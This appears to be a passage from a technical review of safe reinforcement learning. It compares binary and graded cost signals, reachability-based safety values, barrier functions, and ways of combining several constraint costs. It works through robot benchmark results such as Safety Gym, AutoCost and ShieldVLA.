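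### What a cost critic can work out

The cost critic partly makes up for this, because its estimates can take many values even when every cost is 0 or 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 50 steps before a single violating step has a value of about 0.61, and a state 200 steps before it has a value of about 0.13.

The critic can recover some information about depth from an indicator cost. A robot that leaves a hazard at 0.1 per step has ten violating steps ahead of it at the centre but only one at a depth of 0.1. However, the critic learns the number of steps left before the exit rather than the depth itself, so two robots at the same depth have different values if one is faster.

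A critic can also generalise between places. Its input in Safety Gym includes distance readings rather than a map, so a violation at one hazard changes its estimates for similar readings near another. A critic that has learned from earlier violations can still guide the policy in a round with no violations, because raising the predicted cost counts against an action.

A zero-or-one cost does not distinguish near misses from wide ones. Robots C and D missed the hazard by 0.01 and by 2, but both provide training targets of zero. The critic can learn that C's path is more dangerous only if other robots that drove nearly the same path entered the hazard. With a proximity cost, it could learn this from C's path alone.

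The critic also estimates future cost under the current policy, so if that policy reliably brakes in time, the correct estimate for a robot speeding towards a hazard is close to zero. A low estimate can therefore mean that the hazard is far away, or that it is close and the policy handles it well. To tell these cases apart, a method has to estimate how much room the robot will have left.

### The worst margin along a path

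Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control engineering, does this by recording the worst margin along a trajectory instead of adding up costs. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with reward maximisation, so that the constraint applies at every step instead of on average. If $h(s)$ is the signed margin, positive in a violation, their safety value for a policy is

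$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} \; h(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps from $s$. The policy stays safe from $s$ onwards exactly when this value is zero or less. For robots A to D, the safety values at the start of the drive are 0.1, 1, −0.01 and −2. If an indicator replaces the signed margin, they become 1, 1, 0 and 0, which records only whether a violation will occur.

Yu and colleagues use these values to find the feasible set, the states from which some policy can stay safe indefinitely. A state can be safe now and still lie outside this set. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 15 metres from a wall, it has not yet violated the constraint, but it is 10 metres short of its stopping distance, so its best possible safety value is 10. At 30 metres the best value is −5, and at 100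 metres it is −75. An indicator would give 1, 0 and 0 for the three distances.

Yu and colleagues maximise reward inside the feasible set, where they require a safety value of at most zero, and minimise the worst margin outside it, where a violation is unavoidable. Nobody knows the largest feasible set in advance, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, identifies finding it as the main challenge.

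An agent can learn the safety value from single steps because the worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one still to come. If $s'$ is the next state, then $V_h(s) = \max\{h(s), V_h(s')\}$. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, explain that repeated updates with this rule need not settle on a unique answer, which is why most methods use a discounted version:

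$$V_h(s) = (1 - \gamma) \, h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s), \, V_h(s')\}$$

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), for example, fits a discounted reachability value to recorded data from extreme driving.

Discounting can hide a shallow violation. Suppose a robot's margin is −1 and its next state has a safety value of 0.01, so it is about to violate the constraint slightly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted value is $-0.01 + 0.0099 = -0.0001$, which wrongly marks the state as safe. If the margin could only be −1 or 1, the value would be 0.98, which clearly marks the state as unsafe. The binary margin works better here, but with the same discount factor it would also miss a lasting violation that began 69 or more steps ahead.

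Bringing $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces the error but makes learning less stable. Chen and colleagues address this by looking ahead a random number of steps and taking the worst margin observed, so that separate settings control accuracy and stability. They report that, on simulated and real humanoid robots, this method estimates both the safe boundary and the remaining margin better than one-step updates do.

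### Why the sign matters for control

A severity cost could also serve as $h$. Its maximum along a path is zero exactly when the path is safe, so in principle it identifies the same feasible set. But the value would be zero throughout that set, and small errors in a neural network would push it above zero in places, more or less at random. With a signed margin, small errors can misclassify only states close to the boundary.

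The signed value also helps a controller choose actions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses the safety value's slope to pick the action that improves the value fastest. If the value is flat across the whole safe region, the controller has no slope to follow until the robot has left that region.

Barrier functions use the margin to limit how quickly a robot may approach danger. One of the baselines in Yu and colleagues' experiments imposes the condition

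$$\dot h + \mu h \le 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\mu$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\mu = 0.5$, a robot that is 1 metre from a hazard may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second, and a robot that is 0.1 metres away may approach at up to 0.05. If an indicator or a severity cost replaces $h$, both terms are zero everywhere outside the hazard. The condition then holds however fast the robot is going, until it reaches the edge.

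Wang and colleagues' formal test for barrier functions also requires a smooth function whose slope is not zero at the boundary of the safe set. The test checks that at every point on this boundary, some action keeps the function from getting worse. Neither an indicator nor a severity cost meets the requirement, because an indicator jumps at the boundary and a severity cost has a corner there, with zero slope on the safe side.

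A signal can be detailed on one side of the limit and coarse on the other. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a humanoid robot must avoid moving balls. Apart from its balance component, the signal rises from −1 to 0 as a ball gets closer and becomes 1 if the ball hits. The robot's safety value can therefore reflect how narrowly a ball missed, but not how hard one hit.

### How well reachability methods perform

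Yu and colleagues tested their reachability method on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle while staying between two altitudes. The circle extended beyond both limits, so tracking it perfectly would have broken the constraint. Their agent learned to follow the circle closely while staying within the limits. A Lagrangian agent and one with a fixed penalty earned more reward but violated the constraint. The barrier-function agent stayed safe by flying horizontally, so it tracked the circle badly. In Safety Gym, the reachability method again had the best record on violations.

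*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) combines reachability with a policy that can represent several distinct routes, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. When the agent is outside the feasible set, the slope of the safety value guides it towards actions with a smaller worst violation. The method had the lowest cost of those compared on two Safety-Gymnasium speed-limit tasks.

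A reachability method differs from a standard Lagrangian method in its signal, its objective and often its multiplier. An improvement could come from any of these changes, so these results don't isolate the effect of a signed margin.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) argues that the worst margin can be a weak training signal. Suppose a robot cuts through one hazard at a depth of 0.5 and then another at 0.9. If it learns to avoid the first, its safety value at the start is still 0.9, so training does not reward the improvement. A policy could also commit any number of violations shallower than its worst one without affecting the value.

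Their own method uses both a graded cost and an indicator. When the agent can't avoid a violation, it minimises the discounted sum of a severity cost, which reflects how often violations occur and how bad they are. To judge whether the agent can avoid a violation, they use the worst value of an indicator along a trajectory. This value is 1 if the trajectory contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so its average over many trajectories is the probability of a violation. That suits environments with randomness, where a violation is neither certain nor impossible from most states. Averaging the worst margin over trajectories would not give this probability.

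An algorithm can also lose information about severity that the environment provides. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) let each violation reduce the probability that the agent continues to earn reward. If the costs so far add up to $G$, the agent survives with probability $e^{-\kappa G}$, where $\kappa$ sets how harshly violations count. Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and two policies are each safe 90% of the time, but in the other 10%, one has a $G$ of 10 and the other a $G$ of 1,000. Their average costs are 1 and 100, but the agent's survival probability is about 0.9 under either policy.

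Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same. They still prefer survival probability for limits on things like joint torque, where a violation signals that the robot's gait is deteriorating and does not use up a shared allowance.

### Finding the feasible set from binary labels

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue for binary signals even in reachability. They object that discounted safety values shrink as the horizon grows, leaving a smaller margin between safe and unsafe states. Their method, MoViL, learns the feasible set from recorded data using only binary labels.

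The method starts with all the states that are safe now and removes some of them in rounds. In each round, it labels a recorded step 1 if the step contains no violation and ends in a state that remained after the previous round, and 0 otherwise. A network learns to predict these labels, and the method discards states whose predicted chance of a 1 is too low. Ideally, the states left after $k$ rounds are those from which an agent can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. Wang and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, the exact version of the method converges to the true feasible set. The labels are 0 or 1 in every round, so they don't shrink as the horizon grows.

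The method's main weakness is that it can't restore a state it has wrongly discarded. Losing one state can also make the states that lead to it look unsafe, so the error can spread. To limit this, MoViL keeps any state that was followed by enough safe steps in the data. Across 17 robot and driving tasks, it met the average cost limit every time and had the lowest average cost of the methods tested.

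MoViL shows that binary labels can be enough to identify where an agent can remain safe, if the recorded data cover both safe and unsafe outcomes. But the labels don't measure the agent's safety margin. In the braking example, the cars 30 and 100 metres from the wall would both be in the feasible set, and their labels wouldn't show that the first could stop with 5 metres to spare and the second with 75.

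## What is lost when the costs of several constraints are combined?

A robot that must avoid both hazards and vases receives two costs at every step, but training often replaces them with a single number. Combining the costs discards information even if each one describes its own constraint perfectly. If the budgets are above zero, it can also change which policies count as acceptable.

### Three ways to get one number

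The summed cost adds up the entries of the cost vector, while the any-violation cost is 1 if at least one entry is positive. The table shows both for a pair of indicator costs.

| Violation at this step | Cost vector (hazard, vase) | Summed cost | Any-violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Vase only | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

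Neither the summed cost nor the any-violation cost shows whether a violation involved a hazard or a vase. With binary costs, the sum still gives the number of violations, whereas the any-violation cost is the same for one violation as for two. With graded costs, the sum doesn't show how many violations there were or how large each was, since a total of 0.9 could come from one violation of 0.9 or three of 0.3.

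Signed margins need to be combined by taking their maximum rather than their sum, because the largest margin is zero or less exactly when every constraint holds. Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres inside a hazard but 0.8 metres clear of the boundary of its permitted area. Its margins of 0.5 and −0.8 add up to −0.3, which looks safe, but their maximum is 0.5, which correctly indicates a violation.

However, the maximum reflects only the worst constraint. If the same robot were 0.4 metres beyond the boundary instead of 0.8 metres clear of it, the maximum would still be 0.5. The designer also has to put the margins on a common scale before taking the maximum, as with adding severity costs.

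Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, study a formal language for requirements such as "keep the speed below 100 for ten minutes". The standard score depends only on the most critical requirement at the most critical moment, so an optimiser gets no gradient from improving anything else. They call this the masking effect.

Their alternative averages the margins when any requirement is violated, counting each satisfied requirement as zero. If the robot's margins are on their scale of −1 to 1, and positive still means a violation, it scores 0.45 when it breaks both constraints and 0.25 when it breaks only the hazard constraint. When every requirement holds, they use a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to the requirement closest to failing. The sign of the score always shows whether any requirement is violated, but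 swapping the two margins leaves the score unchanged, so one still cannot tell from it which constraint failed.

### Two budgets, one limit

Suppose a designer allows 5 steps in a hazard and 20 steps touching a vase per episode, then replaces both limits with a combined limit of 25. The table shows three policies.

| Hazard steps | Vase steps | Steps with both | Summed total | Any-violation total | Keeps both budgets? |
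|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 | No |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | No |

The first two policies meet the combined limit under either total, although the second exceeds its hazard budget fourfold. The third has as many hazard violations as the second and four times as many vase violations, yet it has the lowest any-violation total of the three. This is because knocking over a vase adds nothing to a step's any-violation cost when the robot is already inside a hazard. The summed cost counts both violations, so the third policy exceeds the combined limit under that total.

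The combined limit never rejects a policy that stays within both budgets, because such a policy has a total cost of at most 25. But it also allows policies that exceed one of the budgets, and an agent that seeks reward will tend to find them if they earn more. Suppose each step in a hazard saves enough time to earn the robot 1 extra unit of reward, and each step touching a vase earns it 0.2. The robot can gain at most 5 + 4 = 9 extra units under separate budgets, but it can gain 25 under the combined limit by using the whole allowance in hazards, which is five times the original hazard budget.

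A combined limit can let the agent exceed the strictest individual limit by more when the individual limits are more unequal. Roy and colleagues allowed their game character to spend at most 10% of its time looking away from the marker, 1% on lava and 1% without energy. A summed limit of 12% would allow it to stand on lava for 12% of the time, twelve times the intended limit.

### When a combined limit is safe

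A combined limit can still guarantee the separate budgets if it is low enough. With indicator costs, any entry that equals 1 makes the any-violation cost 1, and the any-violation cost can be 1 only if the sum is at least 1. So at every step

$$c_i \; \le \; c_{\text{any}} \; \le \; \sum_j c_j$$

Adding this up over an episode and averaging over episodes preserves the order:

$$J_{C_i}(\pi) \; \le \; J_{\text{any}}(\pi) \; \le \; J_{\text{sum}}(\pi)$$

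If the designer limits either combined total to 5, the smaller of the two budgets, both separate totals must also be at most 5. This limit is safe but strict, since it rejects a policy with 5 hazard steps and 20 vase steps, and even one with 3 and 10, which is well within both budgets.

Plotting hazard steps against vase steps is one way to see how strict a summed limit is. The separate budgets allow a rectangle with an area of 5 × 20 = 100. A summed limit of 25 allows a triangle with an area of 312.5, which contains the rectangle. A summed limit of 5 allows a triangle with an area of 12.5, an eighth of the rectangle's area.

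Dividing each cost by its budget helps somewhat. A hazard step then costs 0.2 and a vase step 0.05. A limit of 1 on their sum guarantees that both budgets are met. A limit of 2 accepts every policy that stays within both budgets, but it also accepts some that spend up to twice one budget. No limit on a weighted sum can exactly match the rectangle of totals that meet both budgets.

With graded costs, the total for any one constraint still cannot exceed the summed total, as long as no cost is negative. But the any-violation cost can be higher or lower than both, because it is 1 whether the robot is 0.1 metres or 3 metres inside a hazard.

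Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) report results in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that indicate how often violations coincide. They trained Car on the harder Goal task from Safety-Gymnasium, with separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and setting vases in motion, and also recorded the benchmark's own total. With a budget of 25 for each, the separate totals were 13.72, 2.19 and 14.25, which add up to 30.16. The benchmark's total was lower, at 27.85, as expected if it counts a step only once when two violations coincide.

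The difference of 2.31 is close to the 2.19 steps spent touching a vase, and the two also nearly match at every other reported budget setting. The simplest explanation is that a vase the robot touches is usually moving too. A summed cost would count one bump twice, so the any-violation cost is arguably more sensible here.

Clearly different violations may coincide much less often. In the harder Push task, the agent had 10.69 hazard violations and 7.19 pillar violations per episode, and the benchmark's any-violation total was 17.87, so the two almost never coincided. However, this agent had a separate budget for each type and gained nothing by committing two violations at once. An agent trained on the any-violation cost might behave differently, particularly if vases stood inside hazards.

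With a budget of zero and no negative costs, combining the costs into a sum or an any-violation cost doesn't change which policies are allowed. Either combined cost is zero only when every separate cost is zero. GUARD's zero-budget experiments would therefore accept the same policies with separate costs. Using the maximum signed margin also leaves the set of allowed policies unchanged if the constraints apply at every step. In both cases, combining the costs can still affect how the agent learns.

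### One price for every constraint

A multiplier works like a price. If it is 0.5, training will give up as much as half a unit of reward to avoid one unit of cost. With separate budgets, each constraint has its own price:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda_i \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \bigl( J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i \bigr)$$

With a summed cost and a total limit $D$, they all share one:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \Bigl( \sum_i J_{C_i}(\pi) - D \Bigr)$$

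The policy with 20 hazard steps and 5 vase steps is 15 steps over a hazard budget of 5 and 15 steps under a vase budget of 20. If the multipliers have a learning rate of 0.01, the hazard multiplier rises by 0.15 and the vase multiplier falls by 0.15, stopping at zero if it gets there first. With one combined limit of 25, the total equals the limit, so the single multiplier doesn't change.

If the hazard steps rise to 30, the total becomes 35 and the multiplier rises by 0.1. This also increases the penalty for touching vases, which the robot already does far less than the budget allows. The robot will first give up the violations that earn it the least reward. It might stop touching vases altogether and cut its hazard steps to 25, which would satisfy the combined limit but still be five times the hazard budget.

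An agent trained on the combined cost can still learn what causes violations. The robot senses hazards and vases separately, so a critic for the summed cost can learn that both add to it. Its correct estimate is the sum of the correct estimates of two separate critics. But with only one multiplier, training cannot raise the penalty for hazards while lowering the penalty for vases.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar criticism of methods for constraints that must hold in every state. It describes adding up the violations across all states and penalising the sum with one multiplier as a naive workaround.

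Fixed weights could penalize the two kinds of violation differently. If a hazard step has cost $w_h$ and a vase step has cost $w_v$, their penalties are $\lambda w_h$ and $\lambda w_v$. The multiplier $\lambda$ can change during training, but the ratio of the penalties can't. To reproduce the effect of separate budgets, the designer needs weights that reflect how much extra reward one more violation of each kind would bring when both budgets are used up. The designer usually doesn't know these amounts before training.

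Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find suitable weights. They gave each unwanted behaviour a fixed penalty, which they subtracted from the reward, and tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the only requirement was to look at the marker, all seven sizes satisfied it. When the character also had to avoid lava, only 2 of the 49 combinations met both requirements and performed well on the main task. The lava penalty was 4 times the penalty for looking away in one of these combinations and 20 times in the other. With a third requirement, none of the 343 combinations succeeded.

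This somewhat overstates the problem for a weighted sum with an adjustable multiplier. Roy and colleagues had to find both the overall level of the penalties and their ratios, whereas a multiplier would adjust that level automatically. Training can also fail for reasons other than the weights. Still, the results suggest that guessing suitable weights becomes much harder with each additional constraint.

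Even weights in the right ratio may not keep each cost within its own budget. In the earlier example, a hazard step earned 1 unit of reward and a vase step earned 0.2, so the right weights are 1 and 0.2. The weighted limit is then 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9, and the robot can gain at most 9 units of reward, the same as with separate budgets. However, the weighted limit lets it gain those 9 units either by using both budgets in full or by spending 9 steps in a hazard, which exceeds the hazard budget of 5, and never touching a vase. The tie between these two options would disappear if each extra violation earned less than the last.

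Some methods treat safety as one of several weighted objectives instead of setting budgets. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this does not guarantee safety in general, because whether the trained policy meets the safety requirements depends on the weights.

### Corrections that cancel

Constraints can also conflict with each other. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed to prevent congestion. The car may need to slow down to stay in its lane, but speed up to meet the minimum speed.

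Suppose a policy has two parameters, one for speed and one for steering. The update that reduces collisions fastest is $(-1, 0)$, which slows the car down. If the update that best reduces slow driving is $(1, 0)$, the two add up to $(0, 0)$. The combined cost then produces no update, even if both constraints are over budget and some larger change in behaviour would satisfy them.

Partial cancellation can make one constraint worse. Suppose the correction for slow driving is $(3, 1)$ instead:

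$$(-1, 0) + (3, 1) = (2, 1)$$

To first order, a small step of size $\epsilon$ in a given direction reduces each cost by $\epsilon$ times the dot product of that direction with the cost's own correction. Here the dot products are

$$(-1, 0) \cdot (2, 1) = -2, \qquad (3, 1) \cdot (2, 1) = 7$$

The cost of slow driving falls by $7\epsilon$ and the cost of collisions rises by $2\epsilon$. The summed cost falls by $5\epsilon$, so training appears to make progress even if collisions are the only constraint over budget. A larger single multiplier would weight this direction more heavily relative to the reward, but it could not make it reduce collisions.

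Separate multipliers can. If the multiplier is 4 for collisions and 1 for slow driving, the combined correction is

$$4 \, (-1, 0) + (3, 1) = (-1, 1)$$

The update's dot product with the collision correction is 1 and with the slow-driving correction is −2, so collisions now fall and slow driving increases. The constraints still conflict, but the update improves only the one with the larger weight.

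A guarantee about a sum can be weak for the same reason. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) points out that PCRPO, an earlier method that adjusts conflicting gradients and then weights them equally, guarantees improvement only in the summed objective. In the example above, the sum improves at every such step while collisions become more frequent.

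Yao and colleagues measure the conflict between two constraints by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The cosine is −1 if the gradients point in opposite directions and about −0.95 for the gradients $(-1, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$. Yao and colleagues call two constraints conflicting if the cosine is below a chosen negative threshold, and redundant if it is above a chosen positive one. A pair's label can change during training because the gradients depend on the current policy.

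Redundant constraints have the opposite problem, because their corrections reinforce each other. Slowing down may reduce both speeding and collisions, so the corrections might be $(-1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0.1)$, which add up to $(-2, 0.1)$. This pushes the policy towards slowing down about twice as strongly as either correction alone, which can make it too cautious. The any-violation cost partly avoids this, because it counts a step with both speeding and a collision only once.

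Yao and colleagues say that neither kind of constraint is a problem in itself, and that averaging the gradients should in principle lead to the best policy. But an agent that learns from its own experience can get stuck near where it began and never collect data about better behaviour.

Their experiments suggest that this happens in practice. They gave a simulated car binary costs for crossing a boundary, driving too fast and driving too slowly, because the original tasks had only one cost each. Agents trained with equal weight on every constraint's gradient earned an average reward of 22, and their worst cost averaged 2.9 times its budget. Agents trained with a method that set aside conflicting and redundant gradients earned 197, with a worst cost of 0.72 times the budget. So there were policies that satisfied all three constraints and earned a good reward, but training with equal weights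 seldom found them.

The agents with equal weights still had a separate multiplier for each constraint, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of summing the costs. It does show that separate multipliers do not fully solve the problem. Ni, You and colleagues (2026) say in *CORMA* that separate cost critics do not fully solve it either, because the constraints' gradients can still conflict if they all update the same policy network.

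### What an auditor can see

Someone checking a trained agent cannot tell from a combined total which rule it broke. A total of 25 could mean 25 hazard steps, 25 vase steps or any mixture of the two.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires provide a real example, using an agent that takes its budgets as an input so that they can be changed after training. They first gave hazards a budget of 25 and both vase costs a budget of zero. The agent averaged 5.89 steps in hazards and 1.52 with a moving vase, and the benchmark's total was 7.40. When they moved the budget of 25 to vase motion, the agent averaged 2.36 steps in hazards and 5.16 with a moving vase, and the total was 7.53. The total barely changed, even though the agent's main violation had switched from being in hazards to moving vases.

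The total can also hide a change in a rare violation. With all three budgets at zero, their agent touched vases for 0.34 steps per episode, out of a total of 4.30. If contact with vases doubled, the total would rise by at most 8%. The 95% confidence interval for the total was ±2.18, so an auditor who saw only the total would probably miss the change, which would matter if the rare violation were the serious one.

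The same difficulty arises when several agents share a cost. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes that a shared cost signal does not show which agent was responsible for a violation. It therefore updates each agent's policy using a separate estimate of that agent's contribution, while still updating the multiplier from the exact shared total.

A more useful single number for checking budgets is the largest ratio of any constraint's episode total to its budget, which both Yao and colleagues and Ni and colleagues report. For the three policies in the two-budget example, this number is 1, 4 and 4. A value of 1 or less means that every budget held, so it correctly shows that only the first policy stayed within both budgets. It doesn't show which constraint failed, and it is the same for the second and third policies even though the third touched vases four times as often.

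An auditor's problem is easy to fix if the simulator returns separate costs, as Safety Gym does. A designer can train the agent on a single combined cost and still record each cost separately. The record would show if the agent exceeded its hazard budget, but it wouldn't help the agent correct the violation.

### When one number is enough

Combining costs saves work because a single signal requires only one cost critic, one multiplier and one budget, whereas five separate constraints usually require five of each. Each of those critics has to learn from the same data, which may contain very few violations of some constraints.

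Multipliers also need tuning. Yao and colleagues warn that methods with several multipliers can be sensitive to the multipliers' starting values and learning rates, and can become unstable. Roy and colleagues found that when an agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a requirement, the requirement's multiplier can keep rising until it causes very large, destabilising updates. They rescaled the weights on the reward and the constraints to add up to 1, but with many constraints this can leave very little weight for the reward.

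Separate budgets can require extra computation even after training. Some agents use a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, and take the remaining budget for each constraint as input. Ni and colleagues point out that each extra constraint lengthens this input, and that the computation grows with the square of the input's length. They also found that such an agent severely violated constraints when given combinations of budgets unlike those in its training data.

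The number of budget combinations grows quickly with the number of costs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires used 31 possible budgets for each cost, which gives 31 cases to learn with one cost and 31³ = 29,791 with three. The agent does not have to encounter every combination, since it can generalise between similar ones, and the researchers managed with the same number of training steps as for a single cost.

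A combined cost can also match what the designer wants better than separate costs do. If equal sums of costs mean equal risk, as Ray and colleagues suggest, a policy with 8 hazard steps and 15 vase steps is less risky than one with 5 and 20. Separate budgets of 5 and 20 would still rule out the first policy and allow the second. A single limit of 25 allows both and lets the agent use its allowance where it gains the most reward. In the earlier example, the single limit raised the possible gain from 9 to 25 while allowing the same number of violations.

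Unequal harms don't necessarily require separate budgets either. If one step in a hazard does as much harm as four steps touching a vase, the designer can give hazards four times the weight and limit the weighted total. These weights come from a judgement about harm, so the designer can choose them before training. Weights that reproduce two separate budgets are much harder to find, because they depend on how much reward each violation brings.

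Combining costs into one weighted total works only if less of one harm can make up for more of another. Suppose a delivery robot has one budget for wear on its motors and another for bumping into people. A weighted total would let it bump into people more often if it wore its motors less. A very large weight on bumps would reduce this effect, but then a single bump could use up most of the combined budget and leave little for motor wear. With separate budgets, the designer can set a strict limit on bumps without also restricting how hard the motors work.

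## Do agents learn better from graded costs?

Agents commit fewer violations when the cost starts before a violation occurs, but they usually also earn less reward. It is much less clear whether grading the violation itself helps, because the main experiments changed several things at once.

### Missing a budget of zero

Tairan He and colleagues studied this question in 2023 after CPO and PPO-Lagrangian repeatedly failed to meet a cost budget of zero in Safety Gym. With a budget of 0.5, both algorithms had reduced their average cost per episode to about 0.5.

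He et al. first tried a negative cost budget. If costs are never negative, no policy can meet such a budget, so the algorithm always treats the constraint as violated. CPO came close to zero violations with a budget of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but lost a lot of reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a budget of zero. He et al. explain that a negative budget makes CPO consider only the constraint, whereas a Lagrangian method keeps applying roughly the same penalty.

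### A cost for approaching hazards

They next suspected that the cost was too sparse, which is why they tried the cost for approaching a hazard that stopped CPO's violations at the expense of its reward:

$$c_t = \max(0, \; x_{t-1} - x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the distance to the nearest hazard at step $t$. PPO-Lagrangian did better with this cost, ending with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward, but the other algorithm did worse with it.

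Their appendix tries two variants. The first drops the maximum, so that moving away from a hazard earns a negative cost. Neither algorithm reached zero violations with it, and adding up the costs over an episode of $T$ steps shows why:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_{t-1} - x_t) = x_0 - x_T$$

Without discounting, the total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. A robot can drive through a hazard and still have a negative total if it finishes further from the nearest hazard than it started.

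The second variant is a binary cost that is 0 if the robot moved away from the nearest hazard and 1 otherwise. CPO reached zero violations and PPO-Lagrangian came close, but both lost a great deal of reward. For PPO-Lagrangian, the graded and binary versions removed about the same number of violations, but only the graded version left it with a satisfactory reward.

This is the closest He and colleagues come to a direct comparison of binary and graded costs, but the two versions also differ in other ways. The binary cost is 1 when the distance doesn't change, so a robot that stands still incurs it at every step. The costs also differ in size. If a robot gets 0.01 closer in one step, the graded cost is 0.01 and the binary cost is 1. Under the simple multiplier update described earlier, a cost a hundred times larger makes the multiplier rise about a hundred times faster, and that larger cost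 is then multiplied by it. The agents trained with the binary cost may have lost reward because the penalty was too heavy, which a designer could fix without grading the cost.

### A cost found by evolution

No hand-written cost gave both zero violations and good reward, so He and colleagues used an evolutionary search to look for one that did. They added the output of a 41-parameter neural network to the environment's own cost. The network's only inputs are eight sensor readings that indicate where obstacles are.

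The search began with 50 random networks. He and colleagues trained both algorithms with each network's cost, kept the 10% of networks that led to the fewest violations, and made altered copies of these for the next round. Once more than 10% of the networks led to zero violations, the researchers chose among those networks by reward. The search took about 54 hours, compared with about 4 hours for an ordinary training run.

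Tests of the winning cost covered six environments, including the one used for the search, with two tasks, two kinds of obstacle and three robots. The agents reached zero violations in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and algorithm. The exception was CPO with a four-legged robot, which failed to earn meaningful reward with or without the added cost. In the other 11 combinations, the added cost generally lowered reward.

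The added cost is highest just outside the hazard, much like a safety margin. A designer could draw such a margin by hand, and He and colleagues tried several sizes. A threefold margin also eliminated violations with both algorithms, but agents trained with it earned much less reward than those trained with the evolved cost. This comparison is biased towards the evolved cost, because the search had picked it for its high reward from many candidates with zero violations.

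Neither algorithm reduced the combined cost to zero, and no policy could have, because the network's output passes through a sigmoid, which is always positive. The agents stopped entering hazards while still failing the constraint they were training on. For CPO, this constant pressure to lower the cost may explain much of the improvement, since a negative budget had the same effect. It is a weaker explanation for PPO-Lagrangian, which had not improved with a negative budget. For that algorithm, it seems to matter that the added cost is concentrated near the hazards.

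He and colleagues also trained agents on the evolved cost alone. These agents committed far fewer violations than agents trained on only the environment's cost, but they still committed some. The search had tested the evolved cost only as an addition to the environment's cost, which may be why it did not work as well alone.

### Was the original cost binary?

The main text of *AutoCost* describes the usual cost as an indicator, but its appendix defines the cost of a hazard as $\max(0, R - x)$, a severity cost equal to the robot's depth inside the hazard. For pillars, the appendix gives an indicator that is 1 on contact.

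If the appendix is right, the hazard experiments compared a severity cost with the same cost plus an extra signal outside the hazard, and the pillar experiments made the same comparison with an indicator cost. In both cases, agents without the extra signal failed to reach zero violations. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a signal outside the hazard helps, but they provide little evidence about whether a binary or graded cost works better inside it.

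They also suggest that a severity cost is not enough to remove the last violations. This fits the earlier argument that a severity cost, like an indicator cost, is zero in every training round without a violation.

The definition of cost also affects how to read the results. With an indicator, an average cost of 0.5 per episode means one violating step every two episodes on average. With a depth cost, it could mean five violating steps in every episode, each at a depth of 0.1.

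### Grades from a vision-language model

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compared binary and graded signals for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The method uses a safety critic like those in the reachability methods described earlier, except that positive values mean safe. Training improves the policy only on reward where the critic's estimate is above a threshold, and only on safety where it is below. The paper calls this switch a gate.

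For the graded signal, a vision-language model rates each camera frame on factors such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. Tayal and Nambi combined these ratings into a margin. The binary signal is +1 when the robot is safe and −5 when it collides. They tested both signals in four simulated environments, using the same critic design and gate.

| Environment | Task | Success: binary | Success: graded | Safety cost: binary | Safety cost: graded |
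|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | Drive to a coloured ball | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | Reach a place indoors | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | Fetch an object indoors | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | Move an arm past a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

Success is the share of test episodes in which the robot reaches its goal without any violation. Safety cost is the average total cost per episode. In TurtleBot-Nav, it counts the steps the robot spends within 0.6 metres of the obstacle, so the researchers scored both agents there with a binary indicator.

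Agents trained with the graded signal succeeded more often in three of the four environments, although the gain in Safety-CHORES Nav was only 0.03, the same as the standard deviation between training runs. In the other two, they also had a higher safety cost. In Safety-CHORES Fetch, the binary signal led to higher success and a higher safety cost. So higher success came with a higher safety cost in three of the four environments.

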